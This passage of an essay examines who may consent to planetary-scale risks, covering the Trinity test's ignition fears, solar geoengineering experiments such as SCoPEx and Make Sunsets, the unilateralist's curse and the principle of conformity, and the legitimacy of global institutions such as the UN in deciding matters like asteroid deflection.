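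Accounts differ on the odds of disaster. Nautilus reports that Compton wanted to go ahead only if the chance was less than three in a million. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* puts the figure at slightly less than one in three million, about nine times smaller. Both accounts rely on an interview that Compton gave to the novelist Pearl Buck in 1959. The historian James Hershberg, in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Enormous Uncertainties*, gives odds of three in ten million. None of these figures deserves much weight.

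Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, thought it was wrong to give odds for igniting the atmosphere. According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, he insisted that it was impossible. He also confirmed to the science journalist John Horgan, in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*, that he had been completely certain before the test.

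### Why a correct answer was not enough

If Bethe was right, Trinity never risked igniting the atmosphere, so there was no such risk for anyone to accept. That is a good defence of his physics but a weaker one of letting a few physicists decide how sure they needed to be. If Compton did set a limit of three in a million, he was accepting about 7,000 expected deaths among the roughly 2.3 billion people then alive, and he could not have established by calculation that this was the right limit.

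Hansson gives the example of a revolver. You check it carefully, find it empty, and say you know it isn't loaded. Someone then points it at your head and asks whether he may pull the trigger. You could reasonably refuse, because you now need more certainty than before. Hansson adds that for people who cannot check the experts' calculations themselves, the chance that the experts are mistaken may be the main part of the risk.

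Nine years later, experts at Los Alamos seriously underestimated the hydrogen bomb known as Castle Bravo. They expected it to release the energy of about six million tonnes of TNT, but it released about fifteen million because they had overlooked a reaction in one of its ingredients. Fallout from the test reached inhabited atolls in the Marshall Islands. Later physics has supported the calculation about the atmosphere, but the possibility of such mistakes gave people in 1945 good reason to want someone outside the project to check it.

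We also don't usually judge a gamble only by its result. In another of Hansson's examples, an engineer lets a heavy load cross a bridge that has an even chance of collapsing. The bridge holds, but she was still wrong to allow the crossing. The Trinity physicists were far more careful than this engineer, and that care is what counts in their favour. The atmosphere's survival could not give them any right to decide that they lacked before the test.

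The public did not know about the test. In *5:30 A.M. July 16, 1945*, Calloway reports that a woman whose husband ran a bar near the site recalled soldiers saying they were building a tower but did not know what it was for. A rancher woke to see a strange cloud rising from where her cattle had grazed before the Army took the land. The explosion dropped radioactive fallout on nearby families, whom the Army had neither warned nor moved. The physicists were right that the bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, but ordinary people still bore a risk that nobody had asked them to accept.

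A public debate would have told the enemy about the bomb, which would be a strong reason to keep it secret and accept delegated consent instead. But most members of Congress did not know what they were paying for, and no other country except Britain and Canada, which took part in the project, had delegated anything. Germany had also surrendered two months before the test. By Buck's account, Compton thought it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. On that view, the war could not have justified a serious chance of burning the atmosphere.

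In an essay for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Bethe (1946) called public concern about chain reactions in the air and sea "very well taken" and set out to examine it in detail. His explanation was published eight months after the first nuclear explosion.

### Rules for cooling the climate

Unlike Trinity, solar geoengineering would affect the whole world if it worked as planned. The most discussed method is to spray sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, where it forms tiny droplets that reflect sunlight. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines did this naturally and cooled the planet by about half a degree Celsius for a year or two. Spraying could also change rainfall and damage the ozone layer. People would have to keep spraying to maintain the cooling, because the droplets fall out within a few years.

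No treaty specifies who may carry out geoengineering. In 2010 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity agreed that no geoengineering that might affect biodiversity should take place until it had an adequate scientific basis and governments had properly considered the risks. They made an exception for small scientific studies in controlled settings. The decision isn't binding, and the United States is not a party to the convention.

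At the UN Environment Assembly in Nairobi in 2024, Switzerland proposed a resolution to set up a group of experts to examine solar geoengineering. Some governments, including many in Africa, wanted a stronger stand against using it, and others did not. Switzerland withdrew the proposal when the governments failed to agree. Delegated consent requires governments to decide together, and here they could not agree even on how to study solar geoengineering.

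### The balloon that did not fly

Harvard researchers planned the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx). A balloon would eventually release up to about two kilograms of material, probably chalk dust, some 20 kilometres above the ground, and then fly back through the plume to measure it. The effect on the climate would have been far too small to detect. The first flight, planned for June 2021 from a space centre near Kiruna in northern Sweden, would only have tested the equipment and released nothing.

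In February 2021 the Saami Council, which represents Saami organisations in Finland, Norway, Russia and Sweden, joined Swedish environmental groups in asking for the flight to be cancelled. They complained that the researchers had not talked to the Saami people, the Swedish government or the Swedish public beforehand. They also objected to the technology itself, which they considered too dangerous and a distraction from cutting emissions. The project's independent advisory committee recommended postponing the flight until the researchers had consulted people in Sweden, and the Swedish Space Corporation withdrew. The balloon never flew, and in March 2024 Harvard announced that the project had ended.

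The Saami Council objected to its homeland being used to advance a technology that it thought nobody should develop. It did not claim that one balloon would harm reindeer, and an ordinary weather balloon would have posed much the same threat to people on the ground. The objection was about taking part in a project, so it looks excessive only if consent is limited to physical danger. People can reasonably refuse to take part in something harmless if they think it will lead to something harmful.

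### Free, prior and informed consent

As an Indigenous people, the Saami can base their claim on Indigenous rights as well as on general arguments about risk. The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, adopted in 2007, repeatedly uses the standard of *free, prior and informed consent*. "Free" means without pressure or manipulation, "prior" means before anyone approves or begins a project, and "informed" means that the people concerned understand what it involves. The people decide collectively, through institutions they choose.

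The declaration forbids governments to relocate Indigenous peoples or store hazardous materials on their land without their consent. For other projects that affect their lands, governments must consult them in good faith "in order to obtain" their consent. Lawyers disagree about whether such a project can go ahead if they refuse, and the declaration is not itself binding law. Even if the declaration requires only consultation, the Harvard team started too late, because prior consultation should take place before anyone books the launch site.

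This standard also avoids giving each of eight billion people a veto over any balloon flight, because it protects a particular people with a connection to a place and a history of others taking that place from them. It is harder to apply to deployment. Sulphur sprayed anywhere in the stratosphere eventually spreads over the lands of many Indigenous peoples, and some might want cooling while others refused it. The right was designed for projects such as mines and dams, and it cannot easily settle a disagreement between two peoples who both hold it.

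### Private balloons and private investors

In 2022 Luke Iseman, co-founder of the American start-up Make Sunsets, released balloons containing a little sulphur dioxide from Baja California in Mexico without asking anyone. The company sells "cooling credits" to customers who want to offset their emissions. In January 2023 Mexico's government announced that it would prohibit such experiments, citing the lack of notice and consent. The company continued in the United States, where the Environmental Protection Agency demanded information about its flights in 2025.

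Make Sunsets released far too little sulfur dioxide to cool anything measurably, so it did not impose a planetary risk. But it showed that a start-up could begin solar geoengineering with balloons and paying customers. Mexico could close its territory to the company, but refusing consent does not protect a country from a large release elsewhere.

Stardust, a company founded in 2023 by former Israeli government scientists, is developing its own reflective particle to cool the planet and the equipment to disperse it. It raised $60 million from investors in 2025. Its leaders have said that they would deploy the technology only for governments. That commitment would rule out the company acting on its own authority, but a contract with one government would not supply the consent of the others. Investors who expect a return also have an interest in a government eventually agreeing to deployment,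 so people asked to consent would need information from researchers without that interest.

### The case for research

Defenders of research into reflecting sunlight point out that people have not consented to global warming either. It already kills people through heat, floods and failed harvests, and often does most harm to those who did least to cause it. Cutting emissions is essential, but even if they fell to zero tomorrow, temperatures would stay high for a very long time. Reflecting sunlight is the only known method that might lower them within a few years. A farmer in the Sahel could fairly ask why a Swedish environmental group's refusal should outweigh her wish to find out whether it would help.

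There is some evidence that cooling the planet with sulphur would prevent many more deaths than the sulphur itself would cause. Anthony Harding and colleagues estimated this in a 2024 paper, using a climate model and past records of deaths from heat and cold, though they found that not every region would benefit. Models can be wrong about regional weather, which is one reason defenders want experiments.

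Supporters of the research also argue that ignorance is dangerous too. A government facing a terrible heatwave might start spraying without knowing what would happen, or a company might sell it a poor product. Research could also show that the idea is hopeless, and people could then stop arguing about it. Informed consent depends on someone producing the information. If critics block every small experiment because nobody has consented to deployment, people may never have good evidence on which to give or refuse that consent.

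This is a strong case for small experiments, but unchecked warming isn't the only alternative to geoengineering, and critics fear that research will make governments less willing to cut emissions. Research programmes also create jobs and reputations that depend on the research continuing. Still, the comparison with warming shows that refusing permission is not neutral. If cooling could save a great many lives, those who prevent it also impose a risk without everyone's consent.

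### Does a small experiment need the world's consent?

The *Oxford Principles*, which a group of British academics wrote in 2009, recommend that researchers notify and consult the people affected by their work, and ideally obtain their prior informed consent. The philosopher Pak-Hang Wong complained in *Consenting to Geoengineering* (2016) that writers on the subject often demand consent without explaining what they mean by it. He distinguished explicit, implied and hypothetical consent. The distinction matters because a village can explicitly agree to a balloon launch in a way that the world cannot agree to a new climate.

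Stephen Gardiner and Augustin Fragnière thought the Oxford Principles were too weak, and proposed ten *Tollgate Principles* in 2018. Under the authorisation principle, research programmes, large field trials and deployment should have the approval of bodies that represent the global public, future generations and the natural world. The consultation principle requires researchers to notify and consult those whom their activities materially affect, and to consider the interests and values those people declare. Other principles cover trust, accountability, predictability and the protection of those at risk.

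On this approach, a small experiment and a deployment need different kinds of permission. People near a launch site should have a say about the balloon, and Indigenous peoples should have the stronger protection they are owed on their own land. A wider public should decide whether the programme ought to exist. That seems right, because a chalk plume too small to affect the weather does not need everyone's consent, while a programme meant to prepare for cooling the world should not depend only on the town that hosts its balloon. The weakness is that no body now represents the global public, let alone future generations. If researchers must wait for one, the principles effectively ban much of the work for now.

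Local officials in California also refused permission for an experiment that their consultants had found posed no measurable health risk. In 2024, University of Washington researchers sprayed sea salt from the deck of a retired aircraft carrier in Alameda to study how particles might brighten clouds. The city halted the work when it found out, and the council then voted not to let it resume, partly because members felt that the researchers had not been open with them. Telling people early would have taken little effort and might have saved the experiment.

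Alan Robock and colleagues argued in 2010 that nobody could test the full climate response to stratospheric spraying without doing it at nearly full scale for years, because natural variations in the weather would hide a smaller effect. People would therefore have to decide whether to approve deployment before anyone knew exactly what it would do to their rainfall. Patients accept uncertain treatments too, but they can usually withdraw. A country that regretted its consent after 30 years of cooling could not simply withdraw, and if everyone stopped at once, several decades of masked warming could return within a decade or two.

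## When one actor can act for everyone

A country gains little by refusing to consent to cooling the climate if another country can do it alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine that any of the world's twenty most technologically advanced countries could lower the temperature by releasing sulphate particles. Each country considers the idea separately and wants what is good for everyone. Nineteen conclude that it would do more harm than good, but the twentieth disagrees and goes ahead, and the world cools by almost one degree.

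When several well-meaning actors can each do something harmful alone, the chance that one of them will do it rises with their number. Bostrom and his co-authors call this problem the *unilateralist's curse*. The country that acts may have studied the evidence as carefully as the others and still made a mistake.

### The arithmetic of the curse

Suppose an act has a true value for the world, which is positive if it does more good than harm. Nobody knows this value, so each of *N* actors estimates it. Each estimate equals the true value plus a random error, and an actor goes ahead if its estimate is above zero.

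For a harmful act, let *p* be the chance that any one actor wrongly judges it to be good. If the errors are independent, the actors' chances combine in the same way as the small risks of repeated acts:

chance that someone acts = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Suppose an act has a true value of −1, and actors' errors in estimating it follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1, so that about two-thirds of the estimates fall within one unit of the truth. An actor goes ahead only if it overestimates the value by more than 1, so the probability *p* that a single actor does the harmful thing is about 0.159, or 16 per cent. The chance that at least one actor does it rises to 58 per cent with five actors, 82 per cent with ten, and 97 per cent with twenty, the number in the geoengineering example.

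In the group of twenty, the most optimistic actor decides for everyone, though each actor is no more careless than it would be alone. The highest of five estimates is on average about 1.16 too high, so an act worth −1 will typically look slightly beneficial to whoever likes it most. Economists call the same effect in auctions the winner's curse, because the bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win it and pay too much.

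The curse is weaker for acts that are much more harmful. If the true value of an act is −2, a single actor will wrongly go ahead about 2 per cent of the time. With five actors, at least one will do so 11 per cent of the time, but with a hundred the figure is still 90 per cent. This is a reason to worry about David Grinspoon's prediction that powerful transmitters will spread to small groups and individuals.

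Real cases rarely fit the model exactly. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, imported a dozen or two European rabbits into Australia, and reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm". Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Many other people could have brought in rabbits, and one was enough. But the model assumes that people act purely for the common good, and Austin also wanted something to hunt. *Horsepox synthesis* (Lewis, 2018) asked whether a more recent project was an instance of the curse. Researchers had built the horsepox virus, a relative of smallpox, from manufactured DNA, and critics feared that publishing the method would help someone to recreate smallpox. If one scientist in a hundred pursues such work, the restraint of the other ninety-nine does not prevent it.

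### Votes and vetoes

Five actors could agree that none will go ahead unless a majority is in favour. A harmful act with a value of −1 would then go ahead only if at least three of them mistakenly favoured it, which happens about 3 per cent of the time.

A veto creates the opposite problem. Suppose the act is good, with a true value of +1, and any of the five can block it. Each actor wrongly objects 16 per cent of the time, so at least one of them blocks the act 58 per cent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a Norse myth in which the goddess of the underworld agrees to release the god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him. One giantess refuses, so he stays there. They also mention the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution, although many of those vetoes probably reflect national interests rather than mistakes about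 the common good.

These are the chances of each error when five actors use different rules:

| How many of the five must approve | Chance of doing a harmful act (−1) | Chance of missing a good act (+1) |
|---|---|---|
| One (anyone may act) | 58% | 0.01% |
| Two | 18% | 0.3% |
| Three (a majority) | 3% | 3% |
| Four | 0.3% | 18% |
| Five (anyone may veto) | 0.01% | 58% |

Economists had worked out similar arithmetic for companies. In *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, Sah and Stiglitz (1985) compared a firm in which either of two managers can approve a project with one in which both must. The first accepts more bad projects, and the second rejects more good ones. The better rule depends on the projects the managers would disagree about. If those are worth doing on average, one approval should be enough. If they lose money on average, the firm should require both.

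No single number of approvals is right for every planetary decision. When good and bad proposals are equally common, and people misjudge both equally often, a second approval is worthwhile if a bad project would do more harm than a good one would do good, and not otherwise. This suggests a strict rule for sending messages to the stars, if one believes that the worst outcome is extinction and the best is interesting conversation. The same reasoning suggests a permissive rule for deflecting an asteroid that is certain to hit Earth and kill billions of people, because the disaster would come from failing to act.

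### When everyone makes the same mistake

The formula multiplies the actors' chances together, which is correct only if their errors are independent. Real actors read the same papers, use the same climate models and go to the same conferences. If all five made the same error, they would behave like a single actor and do the harmful thing 16 per cent of the time instead of 58. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the figure would be 41 per cent.

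Shared errors therefore weaken both the curse and its main remedy, majority voting. With a correlation of 0.5, a majority of five would approve the harmful act about 11 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent if their errors were independent. If their errors were identical, a vote would be no better than asking one person, who would approve the act about 16 per cent of the time. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, note that majority voting can tolerate some correlation. But ten enthusiasts who have all accepted the same argument for transmitting would learn little from a vote.

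Actors can also all err in the same direction. If everyone is too optimistic, even a single actor is likely to go ahead, regardless of how many others could act. If everyone is too cautious, the curse might occasionally help by making it more likely that somebody does something worthwhile that most people wrongly fear.

The model also assumes that the actors agree about what would make an outcome good. In 1979 the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced together and published how a hydrogen bomb works, because they thought nuclear secrecy allowed a small elite to set policy without public scrutiny. The governments that knew the secret had all kept it. The magazine and the governments disagreed partly about consequences, such as how much the article would help other countries build the bomb, and partly about how much public scrutiny was worth. Averaging people's estimates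 cannot correct a difference in values. The model does not describe rivals who act because they fear losing to each other, as states do in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a model of competition to build AI that surpasses people.

### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity* for well-meaning people who could each act, or block an action, alone. Under this principle, they should become less willing to do so, enough that the group no longer acts, or fails to act, too often. The paper describes three ways to follow it.

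The first is for the actors to share what they know. If five actors averaged their independent estimates, the typical error would shrink from 1 to about 0.45, and an act worth −1 would look good to them only about 1 per cent of the time. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people who start with the same beliefs, and who know one another's conclusions, cannot go on disagreeing. Real people do go on disagreeing, as both sides of the METI dispute have for decades. Actors may also not know who the others are, and sometimes sharing the information is itself the dangerous act. A scientist deciding whether to publish a recipe for an airborne virus, for example, can't consult everyone.

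Actors who can't communicate can still set a higher threshold for acting. Like a sensible bidder at an auction, each actor can reason that its decision matters only if all the others hold back, and that if they do, they have probably noticed something it missed. In the paper's example, acts are as likely to be good as bad, and their true values vary about as much as the errors in the actors' estimates. Each of two actors should then go ahead only if its own estimate exceeds 0.54, and each of four only if it exceeds 1. By the same arithmetic as before, four actors using that threshold would do an act worth −1 about 9 per cent of the time instead of 50. But they would also miss an act worth +1 about 6 per cent of the time, which four unrestrained actors would almost never do.

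A note in the 2013 version describes a cruder method, in which actors hold back at random. Each actor sees a green light if the act seems good and a red one if it seems bad, and the light is right 75 per cent of the time. If ten actors all obeyed their lights, at least one would carry out a bad act 94 per cent of the time. If each acted on only one green light in five, chosen at random, that would fall to 40 per cent, while a good act would still go ahead 80 per cent of the time. Random restraint would do better than having every astronomer follow their own judgement about sending a message to the stars, though few people would want astronomers to make that choice partly at random.

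Both methods require actors to estimate how many others could act and how reliable everyone is, which people do badly. The paper's third suggestion is to let someone else decide. The actors can keep their opinions, provided they "comply in action, defy in thought". Even an arbitrary rule would help. If only the tallest person able to act may decide, the chance of a harmful act with a value of −1 falls to 16 per cent, however large the group is.

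More plausibly, the actors could follow existing laws and customs, although national laws may only move the problem from actors to countries, because the most optimistic country will have the most permissive law. They could also create a new procedure. American microbiologists did this in 1974, when they paused research on recombinant DNA until a conference at Asilomar, California, could agree on safety guidelines the following February. Or they could hold a majority vote and accept the result. An actor who cannot arrange a vote could imagine one, and act only if most of the others would probably approve.

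Bostrom and colleagues describe a vote among those able to act, mainly because such people are often easy to identify. They note that this electorate leaves out the millions who might be affected. It also leaves out anyone who could have built the equipment but decided against it because it seemed a bad idea, which tilts the vote towards enthusiasts. They add that it might include a country that intends to go ahead whatever the result, which seems unfair to those who have promised to obey. They do not settle who should vote. A majority of the world's observatory directors might make fewer mistakes than the keenest director acting alone, but they would still be a tiny and unusual part of humanity.

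### Galileo, Ellsberg and other mavericks

"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Principle of Conformity" (2016) concedes that its principle might not have improved history. Much of what people now regard as progress came from dissidents who faced hostility from their contemporaries. In 2013 Bostrom and colleagues admitted that the principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Catholic Church and stopped promoting the view that the Earth goes round the Sun. They called this "embarrassing" and left Galileo out of the 2016 paper.

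Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret American history of the Vietnam War, to the press. Most people with access to the documents presumably opposed a leak, so an imagined vote among them would have gone against it. "The Unilateralist's Curse" argues that the electorate could include outsiders, many of whom would have wanted the documents published. That is reasonable in Ellsberg's case, because the war was being fought in the public's name and at its expense. But a lone actor who may choose the imaginary electorate can usually find one that agrees, and then the vote no longer restrains them.

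Their other replies concern the historical record. People may remember the mavericks who succeeded and forget a larger number who failed. Or past societies may have been so deferential that some extra recklessness helped them. The 2013 version adds that humanity may just have been lucky, since centuries of scientific risk-taking could amount to one big gamble that happened to succeed. These explanations are all hard to test. But history is certainly a biased guide to the gravest risks, because nobody would be left to record a gamble that had killed everyone.

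Advising people to defer more could make things worse. *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* (2017) raises the possibility that people already conform by instinct about as much as the curse requires. The authors accept that this could happen, but answer that conformity varies from one field to another, and that scientists now win prizes for originality. The history of METI supports them, since the team behind the Tromsø message went ahead despite the 2015 statement and so was not too deferential.

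Hornbein argues in *The unilateralist's "curse" is mostly good* (2020) that acting alone has benefited society overall. His examples include Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape slavery, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be false. He thinks that fear of punishment, loyalty to friends and the difficulty of finding better ways already hold people back, so a general rule of conformity would mostly slow progress. Where caution is needed, as with weapons, he prefers arguments about the specific harm.

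Tubman's opponents were defending slavery and did not share her idea of the common good, so the model does not cover her case. Her case is still a good reason not to use the principle as an everyday rule, because people who benefit from an injustice can always call those who resist it reckless. Hornbein is also right that the formula cannot show that an act is harmful. It assumes the act is bad and gives the chance of a mistake. If the act is good, the best rule is to let anyone go ahead.

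Hornbein's case is much weaker for planetary decisions. Society can let a hundred inventors try their ideas and keep only the three that work, because the failures do limited damage. It can't do this if one failure is permanent and affects everyone. He also assumes that people generally understand the dangers in fields that need caution, and that well-meaning individuals cause little of the trouble there. Neither is true of METI, where the two sides disagree about whether there is any danger and the senders mean well.

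### What institutions already prevent

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, agrees with the argument but doubts that it matters in most of life, because institutions have adapted to people's errors. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug that might have side effects should pass it on for further tests, even though many other chemists are doing the same, because later trials exist to catch the bad drugs. Most new businesses fail, yet society gains from letting people start them. Armstrong thinks it very unlikely that one city would cool the planet over the objections of the rest of the world, because governments usually settle such matters through long and tedious negotiations.

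He names three situations where this protection is weak. The first is a small chance of an extreme disaster, because such disasters are too rare for institutions to learn from. His example is research that makes flu viruses more dangerous, which scientists defended with internal reviews designed for ordinary experiments. The second is a poorly regulated field, such as petrol in the 1920s, when governments could do little to stop companies from adding lead. The third is a new technology that spreads before anyone has written rules for it, and here he mentions future AI.

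METI (messaging extraterrestrial intelligence) belongs on this list because it could cause an extreme and unprecedented disaster, and the astronomers' declaration doesn't cover first messages. Armstrong's confidence about geoengineering looks less secure, because Make Sunsets launched its balloons without waiting for any negotiations. Still, governments would probably notice and oppose a programme large enough to cool the planet, whereas they might hear of a radio message only after someone had sent it.

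### Fewer mistakes and the right to decide

Suppose the twenty countries agreed that whichever of them had the tallest head of government would decide about cooling the planet. The chance of an act worth −1 would fall from 97 per cent to 16 per cent. People in other countries could welcome that and still ask what right this politician had to change their weather. A majority vote among the twenty would prevent many more mistakes, but they could ask the same question of the twenty, because they would have no part in the vote.

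The 2013 version of the paper compares its rules with the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's account of authority. In Raz's view, someone normally has authority over you if obeying them would help you follow the reasons that already apply to you better than relying on your own judgement would. A reliable voting rule could have that kind of authority over the twenty countries, since each wants to avoid doing harm and the rule helps it do that. This gives a country a reason to hold back when the others vote against acting, but it does not show that everyone else must accept whatever the twenty approve. The rule cannot improve the decision of a farmer in a country that could never have cooled the planet, because she has no such decision to make.

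The philosopher David Estlund rejects more generally the idea that knowing best entitles anyone to power. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (2009), he replies to people who claim power on that basis: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" The economist Bryan Caplan, in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), answered that knowing best seems a much better reason than belonging to the larger group. He has a point against anyone who thinks that numbers alone confer a right to rule. But his argument doesn't help the twentieth country, because the other nineteen dispute its belief that it knows best.

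A body with every right to decide can still be wrong. In the worked example, a majority of five approves a harmful act about 3 per cent of the time, and the figure would be the same if the whole world had elected them. Estlund thinks that a fair decision can bind people even when it is mistaken. For example, after a proper trial, a jailer may not free a prisoner he believes is innocent. The verdict binds him partly because trials tend to reach the right answer, so reliability contributes to a procedure's authority but isn't enough to create it. Estlund adds that there must be limits to how unjust a binding decision can be. A country that loses a fair vote on cooling the climate may have to accept less rain than it wanted, but it is much harder to believe that anyone must accept a mistake that could end humanity.

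## What gives an institution the right to decide for the world

A country that loses a vote on cooling the climate needs a reason to comply even when it thinks the decision is wrong. Philosophers call this a *content-independent* reason. For example, if you join a chess club and promise to follow its rules, you have a reason to obey even a rule you find silly.

In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane explain when bodies such as the World Trade Organization have the right to rule. The officials of such a body must be morally justified in making rules and trying to get people to follow them. The people subject to the rules must also have reasons to comply, or at least not to interfere, that don't depend on what a particular rule says.

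### The consent of states

In the traditional view of international law, an institution gets its right to decide from the consent of governments. All 193 members of the United Nations have accepted its Charter, including the Security Council's power to issue binding decisions.

Buchanan and Keohane reject this answer, mainly because many governments are undemocratic and abuse their own citizens. Such a government has no right to rule, so it cannot give that right to an international body by signing a treaty. Even a democracy may not consent freely if it is weak, because staying out of the World Trade Organization would do a small country serious harm. A voter's choice also has to pass through a parliament, a ministry and an international secretariat, and may end up having almost no influence on what officials do.

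Buchanan and Keohane argue that requiring every government's agreement would give every tyranny a veto. A defender of state consent could say that the requirement also protects weak countries from strong ones, but Buchanan and Keohane reply that weak states have more to fear from powerful states acting outside institutions than inside them, where weak states are in the majority.

The philosopher Thomas Christiano would rely on fair agreements among democratic states instead of a world parliament. Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, thinks the real advantage of this proposal is that states may choose which agreements to enter. That is a good reason to prefer it for trade, but a plan to cool the climate would also affect countries that declined to join.

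### Can an unelected government consent for its people?

In law, a dictator's signature on a treaty binds the state. Whether an unelected government has the moral right to decide for its people depends, I think, on what it agrees to. If it lets foreign rescuers into a flooded province, it is doing what almost anyone there would want. If it accepts money to let an asteroid fall on that province, it is trading away the safety of people who never gave it the authority to do so.

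If only democratic governments can give valid consent, most people have no government that can give it for them. The V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research centre, classes countries with roughly 70 per cent of the world's people as autocracies, though its count includes India, which holds competitive elections. Buchanan and Keohane also warn that a body that answers only to democracies may neglect the world's poorest people, because democracies tend to be richer.

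A world democracy would solve this, but Buchanan and Keohane, like Valentini, think it is out of reach for now.

### Authority as a service

Joseph Raz's theory bases authority on helping you follow the reasons you already have, and it does not require your consent. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he adds that an authority should base its orders on those reasons, and that you should follow the orders instead of weighing the reasons yourself. On this view, a passenger should not treat the captain's order to abandon ship as just one more consideration.

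This works well for predicting an asteroid strike. If astronomers calculate that a rock will hit your city next month, you will protect your family better by believing them than by studying the sky yourself. But their authority depends on who is listening. A government with good telescopes and its own experts has less reason to defer than one without them.

The theory is much less helpful when people's reasons conflict. Suppose a space agency could move the impact from one city to another. People in the first city would have an excellent reason to follow its plan, and people in the second would have an equally good one to resist. Raz could appeal to a duty they may share to minimise deaths, but someone must still show that this duty outweighs the second city's claim to be left alone. Raz later added that on some matters it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide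 correctly. Whether a city should accept a danger for the sake of strangers could well be such a matter.

### A standard for imperfect institutions

Buchanan and Keohane propose a standard that falls between the consent of states and world democracy. Democratic states that respect their citizens' rights should normally go on consenting to the institution. The institution should also do well on three other tests:

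- *Minimal moral acceptability.* It must not persist in serious injustices, above all violations of the least disputed human rights, such as those to physical security and subsistence.
- *Comparative benefit.* It must provide benefits that people could not otherwise get, and no feasible and acceptable alternative should do much better.
- *Integrity.* It must not depart grossly from its own procedures and goals. In the UN's Oil-for-Food programme of the 1990s, which let Iraq sell oil to buy food, more than half the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein and his associates.

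An institution has a stronger claim to rule the more of these tests it passes and the better it does on each. An institution that fails one might still be legitimate if the alternative is bad enough.

Outsiders often can't tell how well an institution is doing, so Buchanan and Keohane also require openness to correction. Officials must justify controversial policies in public and release information that critics can use. Outsiders must also be able to challenge the institution's goals and whom it answers to. The World Bank, for example, has long been accountable, but mostly to its biggest donors. If an institution persistently hides information that critics could use, that is a reason to presume it illegitimate, just as you would distrust a used-car dealer who wouldn't let a mechanic look at the car.

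This is a sensible standard for a trade body, which makes many decisions and can learn from the bad ones. A body that commits the planet to one irreversible act would have to let critics challenge its plan beforehand.

### Does the standard reach beyond the state?

Thomas Nagel doubts that demanding standards of political justice apply between countries. In "The Problem of Global Justice" (2005), he argues that a state owes its citizens a special justification because it forces them to obey and claims to act in their name. International bodies rest on bargains between governments, and he thinks they do not owe individuals the same justification. *Extra Rempublicam Nulla Justitia?* ("No justice outside the state?") summarizes his conclusion that there can be no global justice because there is no global state. He still accepts that everyone has basic human rights.

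*Global Justice in a Globalizing World* replies that theories like this focus too narrowly on coercion by the domestic state. It argues that global institutions and rules also form a coercive system, because together they determine people's basic life prospects, and that this system must therefore ensure that everyone can secure a minimum of food, water, shelter, education and health care.

"Coercive" is a strong word for some of these rules, and Nagel could object that a country can leave a trade agreement in a way that a citizen cannot leave the tax system. The argument that global rules are coercive is more convincing for the Security Council, which can impose sanctions on a country that never agreed to them. Nagel's doubt also applies less to Buchanan and Keohane's standard than to a theory of full global justice, because they separate legitimacy from justice and their minimum moral test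 requires little more than the human rights he accepts.

Planetary decisions weaken Nagel's case further, because nobody can opt out of them. People who face death because of someone else's choice seem entitled to a justification, even if, as Nagel could reply, neither an asteroid nor a radio message coerces anyone.

### One state, one vote

The astronomers' declaration on alien signals refers any reply to the UN. People often suggest the General Assembly for other planetary decisions because each member state has one vote. Tuvalu has about 10,000 people and India about 1.45 billion, so one Tuvaluan's share of a vote is about 145,000 times as large as one Indian's.

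Important questions in the UN General Assembly need two-thirds of the members present and voting, or 129 votes if all 193 take part. By rounded UN estimates for 2024, the 129 least populous members have about 710 million people, just under 9 per cent of the world's 8.2 billion. They could pass a resolution against the votes of the other 64 members, which have about nine-tenths of humanity. With all members voting, 65 can block a two-thirds majority, and the 65 least populous have only about 1 per cent of the world's people.

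A two-thirds vote of governments in the UN General Assembly need not represent most people. In the extreme case, small countries could outvote the large ones, though they don't vote as a bloc against them. If votes were weighted by population, India and China together would have about 35 per cent, enough to block any decision that needs two thirds, and China's people did not choose their government in a competitive election. In any case, Assembly resolutions on choices that commit the whole planet are only recommendations.

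The Security Council has 15 members and can make binding decisions. A substantive decision needs nine votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it. Those five countries have about a quarter of the world's people, but France and the United Kingdom have less than 1 per cent each.

The Security Council does badly on Buchanan and Keohane's standard. They argue that the Council now treats stopping mass violations of human rights as one of its main goals, and that its legitimacy suffers if its way of making decisions prevents it from doing so. The Council is also very hard to reform, because all five permanent members must ratify any amendment to the Charter, so any one of them can block the abolition of the veto. Its best defence is comparative benefit, since no other body can bind every government in a crisis.

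### Who would order an asteroid deflected?

Deflecting an asteroid is a good test for these theories because doing nothing is also a decision. If governments argue until it is too late to launch, the people in the asteroid's path suffer the same result as if governments had voted not to deflect it.

Two international groups have handled the early stages since 2014. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) links observatories and other institutions that find asteroids and calculate their orbits. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) brings together space agencies that could contribute to a deflection. It had 20 members in October 2025, according to the Global Challenges Foundation. IAWN and SMPAG's *Status report by the International Asteroid Warning Network* (2017) sets out when each should act:

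| Action | Chance of impact | Size of asteroid | Time until impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAWN issues a warning | Over 1% | Over 10 metres | No limit |
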